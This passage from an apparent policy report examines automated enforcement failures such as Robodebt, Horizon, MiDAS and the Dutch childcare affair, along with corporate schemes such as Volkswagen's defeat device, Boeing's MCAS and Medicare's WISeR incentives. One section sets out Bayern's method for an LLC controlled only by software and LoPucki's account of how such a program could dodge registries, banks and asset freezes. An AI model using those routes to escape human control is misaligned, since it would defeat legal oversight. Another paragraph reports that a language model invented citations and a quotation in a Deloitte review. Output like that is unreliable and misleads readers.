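The FTC could learn more than an ordinary reader because it can legally order companies to answer its questions. Some passages in the published report are blacked out, so outsiders know what kinds of rights the investors have but not every term. If a laboratory released a dangerous model after its largest investor had pressed for an early launch, a regulator would want to know whether the investor had a contractual right to be consulted, and could not determine that from publicly listed shareholdings alone.

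### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data centre project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Fortune (2025). A holding company, Beignet Investor, raised $27.3 billion for the project by selling bonds. Meta will use the whole site but does not include the venture's debt on its balance sheet.

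Meta will rent the buildings for four years at first, with options to extend. Leases of this kind usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. The short lease is a risk for the lenders, because Meta could leave long before the bonds are repaid. Meta therefore gave the venture a guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must make a capped payment based on the site's value at the time.

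Suppose, for example, that Meta leaves after eight years, that the guarantee covers any shortfall below $20 billion, and that the cap is $5 billion. These figures are invented, and the real terms are more detailed. If the site is then worth $18 billion, Meta pays $2 billion. If it is worth $12 billion, Meta pays $5 billion and someone else bears the remaining $3 billion. Meta therefore carries some, but not necessarily all, of the risk of owning the site.

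American accounting rules changed after Enron, and a 3% outside stake is no longer enough to keep an entity off a company's books. A company must now include certain entities in its accounts if it is their "primary beneficiary". Roughly, this means that it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's finances and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. Meta concluded that it was not the primary beneficiary, according to Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*.

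Its auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but listed the question as a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgement. In an opinion piece, IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the risk the bond investors thought they were taking. Reasonable accountants could disagree about which activities matter most to a data centre's finances. Meta has disclosed the lease and the guarantee, whereas Enron's treatment of Chewco depended on a side agreement that undermined the test.

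A careful reader can identify the owners, the tenant, the bond issuer and the main promises between them, and can see that the auditor found the accounting difficult. She cannot read EY's working papers, and she could not learn from any document what the site will be worth in 2033 or whether Meta will still want it.

Software that reads only balance sheets would miss the arrangement. If a regulator ranked companies by reported debt, Meta would rank the same whether or not the guarantee was likely to cost it billions. A better program could find the guarantee in the notes to the accounts, but it would still have to estimate the chance that Meta leaves. Even a model that matched an accountant's balances exactly, which was the task in AccountingBench, would only reproduce the accountant's judgement about what to include.

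### Companies run by software

Behind all these structures there are people whom a court could question. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company with nobody behind it. The form he had in mind was the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves. His method has three steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member and puts some money into it.
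2. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members and the program in charge.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and go to court, so the program would in effect have these powers too. The law would not have to recognise the program as a person, because it already recognises the company.

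One objection is that many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern suggested ways around this, such as having two such companies own each other so that each always has a member. Critics reply that legislators never intended this result and that a judge would probably refuse to allow it. They may well be right about how a court would rule, but a company could operate for a long time before anyone challenged it.

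Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, was more worried about the consequences. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies run by software would be especially suited to crime, partly because the threat of prison does not deter a program. He also doubted that governments could prevent such companies. States and countries compete for registration fees, so if one banned these companies, another might accept them. Companies often do not have to tell registries who controls them, and a person could hand control to software or take it back without changing the public record.

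A court could still freeze such a company's bank account or order its suppliers to stop serving it. That might stop one company, but it would do less to deter a program that had already moved its money and copied itself into another company. Victims would also be able to claim only against the first company's remaining assets.

No confirmed example of such a company seems to be publicly known. Since 2021 Wyoming has let LLCs register as decentralised autonomous organisations, which software can partly manage, but these LLCs still have members. If LoPucki is right about registries, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

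Banks may be a bigger obstacle than company law, because they generally have to identify the people who own or control a business before opening an account for it. A program could try to avoid banks by using digital currency, or it could pay someone to act as the company's manager and sign whatever the program drafted. The bank would then have a real person's name, but that person might know nothing about the company's decisions.

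## Public inquiries into automated enforcement

Public records usually don't show what the people in charge knew. A public inquiry can order officials to hand over emails, drafts and legal advice, and can question them under oath. Several governments have held inquiries after automated enforcement harmed many people. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) have examined other cases.

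Public inquiries examine systems that already seem to have failed, so these cases cannot show how often automated enforcement fails. The systems that have not been investigated might all be fair, or some might be harming people who don't yet know that others are affected. Inquiries are also more likely to uncover wrongful penalties than missed breaches, because nobody appeals when a breach is missed.

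The table gives the size of six failures. The numbers count different things, from a suspended payment to a criminal conviction.

| System | Period | People affected | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 to November 2019 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Spread a person's pay evenly over a period and compared it with what they had reported |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | About 2005 to 2019 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | From 2013, scored claims to choose which ones officials examined |
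| Horizon, UK Post Office | Prosecutions from 1999 to 2015 | More than 900 people convicted | Calculated how much money each branch should have |
| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | October 2013 to August 2015 | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | Compared claims with employers' records and issued penalties |
| Job seekers' penalties, Australia | April 2022 to July 2024 | About 1,000 people | Cancelled benefits without the human decision that the law required |
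| Child benefit, UK | 2025 | About 23,500 families suspended, many of them still entitled | Matched claims with records of travel abroad |

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned too much to receive them in full. The amount of benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which claimants reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax office's figures came from employers and covered longer periods. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court ruling, describes how the scheme combined the two:

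1. Software divided the pay in a person's tax record equally among the fortnights it covered.
2. It compared the result with the income the person had reported.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline.
4. If the person sent no evidence, or not enough, the system assumed that the equal amounts were correct and issued a debt.
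5. If the person did not pay, the government could take the money from their tax refund or bank account.

Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. The shop then has no shifts for her, so she earns nothing for the next 13 and claims benefits, correctly reporting an income of zero. She stays on the shop's books, and the tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

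The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would get A$50. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bill her for A$5,850 that she did not owe.

Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unlikely to be accurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student might work full-time from July to January and claim benefits from February in the same tax year.

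The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,070 per person, and recovered A$751 million of it. When officials recalculated some of the debts from payslips, they found that the person owed at least as much as the government had taken. But the government had claimed the money without evidence of what people earned in each fortnight, and left them to disprove the debt. Many had trouble finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier.

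Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which was based on actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The inquiry found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

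Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an agency's decision with its own. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the agency went on averaging everyone else's income. The agency could have appealed to have a court decide whether the method was lawful. An agency in this position has a reason not to appeal, because it can keep the scheme however many individual cases it loses, but may have to end it if it loses in court.

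The agency's failure to appeal also kept the rulings out of public view, because the tribunal's decisions became public only at its second tier. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that this "shielded" the department from bad publicity. A claimant who received a letter in 2018 would probably not have known that the tribunal had already rejected the same calculation many times.

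Even officials may not have had all the relevant information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) cites the inquiry's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or bringing important ones to senior staff. An earlier Ombudsman investigation did not stop the scheme either, and the inquiry found that officials had obtained the resulting report by deception.

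Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017, when the Robodebt scheme had already attracted heavy public criticism. A test case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, first went to court for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the agency reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. In a second case, for Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid.

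The class action that followed shows that an inquiry can uncover much more than an ordinary lawsuit. In 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, recalling the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The inquiry then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

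In June 2026 Beach replaced the first settlement with one totalling A$548.5 million. He thought the case against the officials was stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when the problems were well known. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any particular official broke the law. The two settlements and the refunds could cost the government about A$1.4 billion. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

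The inquiry recommended that agencies identify important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them. It did not propose that every ruling bind an agency in all similar cases. A tribunal can be wrong, but an agency that thinks so can appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services said it would review another large group of debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal ruling two months earlier had cast doubt on that interpretation.

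### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the authority usually demanded the whole benefit back, not just the part in doubt.

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and she pays €2,000, but she can prove that she paid only €1,500. A proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by about €420 to reflect the missing €500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the full €10,000. The authority refused many parents a payment plan because it had labelled their conduct intentional or grossly negligent, so some lost their homes or jobs.

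From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning system to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, which affected who faced these checks. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials had to review the highest-scoring claims by hand but were not told why the system had picked them. An official with only a high score to go on might well look for something wrong and find it in an incomplete file.

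This model selected only some of the victims. Fraud teams also targeted all the parents who used a particular childminding agency, and stopped their benefits before establishing what each parent had done. The model also did not determine how much anyone owed. If the authority had picked claims at random, it would not have singled out foreigners, but a missing receipt would still have ruined the families it picked. Keeping the model but demanding only the amount in doubt would have made the typical bill far smaller, though the selection would still have been discriminatory.

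Parents appealed, and for years they lost. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In Australia, the government ignored a tribunal that kept rejecting its method, but the top Dutch court agreed with the government, so an individual appeal could achieve little even when a parent had good evidence about her own case. The authority also gave some parents incomplete files, and later released versions in which it had blacked out many pages.

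The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents from one childminding agency and saw that the authority had treated them all alike. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, an official in the authority, wrote an internal memo advising it to compensate these parents, but it did not. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept reporting on the affair, and two members of parliament kept asking questions.

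In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed ministers and tax officials, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned the next month. The committee's work was valuable because no single body had caused the harm. A court hearing one parent's appeal could have considered the rule, but would have had no reason to ask how parliament came to pass it or how the model selected that parent.

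### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is the accounting system that the UK's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. The technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, often alongside a shop on the same premises. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

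Horizon's final step was a subtraction, but the system was large and had many faults. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to record the transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, so she pressed the button several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Its records showed that £32,000 had arrived, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A subpostmaster might find duplicates like these, but other faults left no trace that subpostmasters could see. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

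Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement because it seemed burdensome, and the courts fell back on a presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. If a subpostmaster produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable, but the evidence was in error logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office.

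Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, represented himself, and could not show what was wrong with Horizon. In 2007 he lost and had to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Other subpostmasters would have seen from his case what challenging Horizon might cost.

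The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Like the unpublished rulings on Robodebt, this kept people with the same problem from learning about each other. *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, brought many affected subpostmasters together in a campaign. In 2019 he and 554 others won a High Court ruling that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that its early version was "not remotely robust". The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle the case, but legal and funding costs took most of it.

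As with Robodebt, an internal warning came to light much later. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed faults he knew about. Lawyers for people already convicted did not get this advice until 2020. The Court of Appeal began to quash convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by law in 2024. A public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, on the harm to victims and the schemes to compensate them, in July 2025. The inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

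The presumption was only one reason for the convictions. The Post Office was the supposed victim, and it also investigated the alleged crimes and decided whether to prosecute. It already had a legal duty to disclose evidence that would help the defence, and often failed to do so. A stricter rule on computer evidence would have helped only if the Post Office had followed it.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly, which still applied. Restoring the old rule, which required proof that the computer was working, would be wasteful because almost every trial now involves text messages, phone records or card payments. One compromise would be to keep the presumption for ordinary devices but require a prosecutor who relies on a specialised system to disclose its known faults, error logs and audits. A subpostmaster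 could then ask for the records of a fault without already knowing about it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared benefit claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In some cases MiDAS spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as Robodebt later did.

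Someone who learned of the accusation only when the state took her tax refund had usually missed the deadline to appeal. Lawyers and a university legal clinic began to see many similar cases, and a federal lawsuit and a report by the state's auditor general followed. The agency then reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
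|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

This review is unusual in giving an error rate, because the agency reopened all the cases and not just those of people who complained. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but this may be because they dealt with different kinds of case. Even with staff involved, 44 of every 100 people found guilty were wrongly accused, so the result is weak support for human review.

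### Failures since the Robodebt inquiry

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people who receive unemployment benefits but do not complete required activities, such as job applications. Until 2022, people who repeatedly failed to complete these activities automatically lost their benefits. The law then changed to let officials decide whether to cancel payments, but nobody updated the IT system to include this step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system kept cancelling payments from April 2022 until July 2024, when the head of the employment department stopped the cancellations.

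Reports differ slightly on how many people had their payments cancelled. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* gives 964, while InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* gives more than 1,000. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* mentions another 45 people whose payments were cancelled under a different section of the law, which probably explains the difference.

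Some of these cancellations may have been the right result, since an official with discretion could still have cancelled the payment. But no official had considered whether the person was ill or had another good reason. Appeals were unlikely to expose the fault, because most of the people affected did have missed appointments or applications on their record and could not have known that software had made a decision the law now left to an official. There were also only about 37 cancellations a month, so complaints did not suddenly increase.

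The 2022 law also required the department to set up a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for its digital systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the department still had not done so. The department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promises compensation for people who suffered harm and an end to automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide.

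The department had also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system. Deloitte found that it had become "increasingly unstable", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the published review cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from the judge in the Amato case. Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee. Readers could no longer assume that anyone had checked the review's sources before the department published it. The false references don't prove that Deloitte was wrong about the system, however, and the department said the main findings still stood.

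In the UK, parents generally lose child benefit if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began to use Home Office travel records to find parents who seemed to have left and not returned. It suspended their benefit and asked them to prove they still lived in the UK. The records were incomplete. A family from Belfast could fly out on holiday, return through Dublin and drive home without passing a British border check, so the records would show their departure but not their return.

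HMRC had checked payroll records during its trial of the scheme, but it dropped the check when it expanded the scheme. The records would have shown that many of these parents were still working in the UK. The Belfast news site *The Detail* and the *Guardian* exposed the problem in October 2025. HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check, and said it would give families a month to reply before stopping their payments. The scheme did less damage than Robodebt, partly because journalists found many cases within weeks and HMRC conceded quickly.

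### Why simple mistakes lasted so long

Only the Dutch affair involved a model too complex for the officials who used it to understand. An investigator has to compare how such a model treats different groups to find its bias, as researchers did with American tax audits. Most of the other mistakes were much easier to find. Anyone who worked through one irregular earner's fortnights by hand would have seen the error in averaging, and a lawyer could have spotted the missing step by comparing the 2022 law with a diagram of the cancellation process. Horizon's faults were harder to trace because they appeared only in certain conditions, but Fujitsu had records of many of them.

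In most cases the agency also treated missing evidence as proof of guilt. Agencies imposed debts on claimants who could not find old payslips, reclaimed the whole benefit over a missing receipt, and treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. When officials had to gather the evidence themselves, they had to limit the number of people they accused, but software lets an agency send out thousands of demands and leave each recipient to do the checking.

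Christiano assumed in his story about automated regulation that people would stop a danger once someone could explain it to them. These cases suggest he may have been too optimistic about institutions. People inside and outside the agencies explained the mistakes in plain language, but Robodebt ran for more than four years and prosecutions based on Horizon for about sixteen. Opacity also mattered, but it was mostly the ordinary secrecy of unpublished rulings, withheld legal advice and redacted files. In Bovens's terms, the Australian tribunal could get an account of the agency's conduct and judge it, but the consequences were limited to the individual case.

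None of this amounts to capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The people under scrutiny were mostly benefit claimants and small shopkeepers, who had no influence over the rules. The agencies gained from false positives because they were trying to save money or recover losses. Suppliers have their own reasons to play down faults, but those do not explain why Robodebt lasted as long as it did, since its flaw was in the government's own method.

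Inquiries found ignored warnings in the Robodebt, Dutch and Horizon files, but these cases alone do not show how well such warnings predict failure. Lawyers probably raise doubts about many programmes that turn out to be lawful, and no inquiry searches those programmes' files. Testing this would require comparing the legal advice on programmes that failed with the advice on similar ones that did not.

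The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts and that Australia consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. Even a small audit could have exposed the worst automated enforcement systems. If 85% of Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong, an auditor who rechecked a random 100 in the first month could have expected to find about 85 errors. For Robodebt, an auditor could have checked 100 debts against payslips. But Robodebt officials already had legal advice and tribunal rulings against the method, so another critical report to them might have changed nothing. The auditor would have needed the power to publish the results, or to suspend the repayment demands until a court had ruled.

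## Cases of suppliers and regulated firms that distorted the checks

In most of the failures that public inquiries examined, the government agency itself did the damage, but in other cases a company distorted enforcement for its own benefit. A camera supplier bribed the official who bought its cameras, a carmaker programmed its cars to cheat a test, and an aircraft maker hid information from a regulator that relied on the company's own staff. These cases are known because someone exposed them, so they can't be used to judge how often companies do such things or which methods escape detection. In a fourth case, still under way, the American government is paying technology companies a share of the money it saves when they refuse requests for medical treatment. Nobody has proved that any of them has abused the arrangement.

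### Redflex and Chicago's cameras

Redflex Traffic Systems, based in Arizona, supplied Chicago's first red-light cameras. John Bills, a city transportation official, managed the programme for nearly a decade. Redflex hired Bills's friend Martin O'Malley as a contractor and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras. O'Malley testified that he often handed Bills the bonus money in envelopes over restaurant meals, according to the Department of Justice. Redflex also gave Bills golf trips, hotel stays and meals, according to the department's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*.

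Chicago paid Redflex about $25 million between 2004 and 2008. It then awarded the company a $33 million contract without competition, followed by a $66 million deal for nearly 250 more cameras. Fox 32 Chicago's *Former City Hall insider gets 10 years in red-light camera scam* reports that the contracts totaled $131 million and that O'Malley passed on $560,000 in bribes, which is less than half of 1% of the contracts' value. A city could hardly pay its officials enough to make such bribes unattractive, so it has to rely on the chance of catching those who take them.

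A jury convicted Bills on every count in January 2016. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $2 million, according to Reuters' *Former Chicago official gets 10 years in red light camera bribe case* (2016). Karen Finley, the former chief executive of Redflex, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received 30 months. O'Malley cooperated with investigators and received six months, according to an account by the FBI. Redflex avoided prosecution by cooperating, and in February 2017 it agreed to pay the city $20 million, as Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago* reports.

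The convictions were for bribery, and Redflex was a supplier, not one of the regulated drivers. Carpenter and Moss allow that outside interests can capture a regulator, and the evidence of intent and action here is about as strong as it could be. But the trial was about how Redflex won its contracts. Bills had a reason to want more cameras whether or not they made junctions safer, and the network eventually generated more than $600 million in fines and fees. Showing that Redflex had captured enforcement, and not just purchasing, would require evidence that the city put cameras where safety did not justify them.

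Automation made little difference to the bribery or its discovery. A company could have paid the same bribes to sell parking meters to the city, and an engineer who tested every camera might have found nothing wrong. The *Chicago Tribune* exposed the scheme in 2012, according to Prison Legal News' *Red Light Traffic Camera CEO Sentenced for Corruption in Ohio and Illinois*, and prosecutors proved it largely with evidence from people who had taken part.

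### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. According to Good Morning America, the Justice Department alleged that engineers created the software in 2006, after they failed to design a diesel engine that would meet new American limits and still appeal to customers.

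The official test followed a fixed routine in a laboratory, so repeating it would have produced the same false pass. Researchers at West Virginia University instead put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, while the third car, made by BMW, mostly stayed within it. The instruments, or road driving in general, were therefore unlikely to explain the high readings. When regulators confronted Volkswagen, it at first denied using software to cheat the test, then admitted it in September 2015. Employees kept deleting files after the admission, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

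In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion total is about $7,300 per car, on top of an earlier $15 billion settlement with environmental authorities and owners.

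This was fraud and not capture, because Volkswagen deceived the regulators without getting them to weaken the limit.

Automation made the cheating easier in this case, because once engineers had written the program, Volkswagen could copy it into every car at almost no cost and without any mechanic or test driver needing to know. But copying also made the fraud easier to uncover once someone took a different kind of measurement. All the cars of a given model had the same software, so the researchers needed only a few cars to find a problem affecting hundreds of thousands. The code was also good evidence of intent, since a program that responds to a test is hard to explain as an accident. Even so, regulators relied on the laboratory test and missed the cheating for years, starting with cars from the 2009 model year.

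### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. American law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these authorised representatives approved designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. They knew the aircraft well, which is the main argument for delegation, but delaying the aircraft could harm their careers.

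The 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that 39% of the authorised representatives who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although some authorised representatives knew of it.

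Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed, by concealing that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group had been told. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

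The case combines a conflict of interest created by delegation, a deception that Boeing admitted, and some evidence of capture. The House committee described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts after Boeing objected to the experts' decisions. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, one would still have to show that the managers gave way because of Boeing's efforts, not because they thought its engineers were right. Congress had also encouraged delegation for years, partly because the FAA lacked staff.

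Although MCAS was automated, people decided what to test, what to report and what to leave out of the manuals during its approval. After the first crash, automatic flight recorders showed investigators that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying until after the second. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more say over who could act on its behalf, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and prohibited them from interfering with the FAA's authorised representatives.

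### Medicare's payments for refusals

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have mostly treated patients without asking for approval first. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, estimates that traditional Medicare made $34.0 billion in improper payments in 2026, or 7.3% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*. This includes paperwork mistakes as well as fraud. Some services also became much more expensive, such as skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds. Average spending per service on these rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF research cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

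In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including skin substitutes and spinal injections for back pain. A doctor can ask for approval before providing a service or have the bill reviewed before Medicare pays it. One technology company in each state does the reviews and may use AI.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the companies earn money from requests for approval:

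1. A company qualifies for a payment when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. It earns nothing for an approval.
2. CMS takes the average regional cost of the service as the amount saved.
3. CMS applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed.
4. The company loses the payment if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal.

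The document does not give the payment rate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, says the companies can receive up to 20% of the savings. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, gives a figure of up to 25%. It also reports a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

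CMS reduces payments to companies with low quality scores, but EFF found in the records that the reduction is only 5–10%. Suppose that a company earns $200 per refusal and makes 1,000 justified refusals. If it also makes wrong refusals that nobody overturns, and CMS cuts its payments by 10% as a result, it would earn:

| Wrong refusals that stand | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | No cut |
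| 100 | $220,000 | $198,000 |
| 200 | $240,000 | $216,000 |

In this invented example, the cut makes 100 wrong refusals unprofitable but not 200, because the percentage does not rise with the number of wrong refusals. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot, and these penalties are probably a stronger deterrent if companies expect CMS to use them.

A licensed clinician must also review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. A company can be paid only once per patient for a given service, and it bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission. CMS therefore believes the companies gain by getting the decision right the first time, not by refusing, according to DLA Piper (2026). This argument works only if the doctor persists, because if the doctor or patient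 gives up, the company keeps the payment and has no further costs.

Medicare has previously paid contractors, its Recovery Audit Contractors, according to the results of their reviews. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) notes that healthcare providers criticised them for refusing claims too aggressively. Providers, however, have an interest in getting their claims paid. Medicare pays the contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

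### The pilot's first results

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, approved only 47% of requests up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. CMS chose the services because it suspected many were wasteful, so these figures do not show that the refusals were wrong.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the use of these services in the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states and the remaining services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real fall in services that CMS had planned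 to include but left out, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the reductions. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, so part of the early fall may have been delayed treatment. Neprash said that the study could not establish whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

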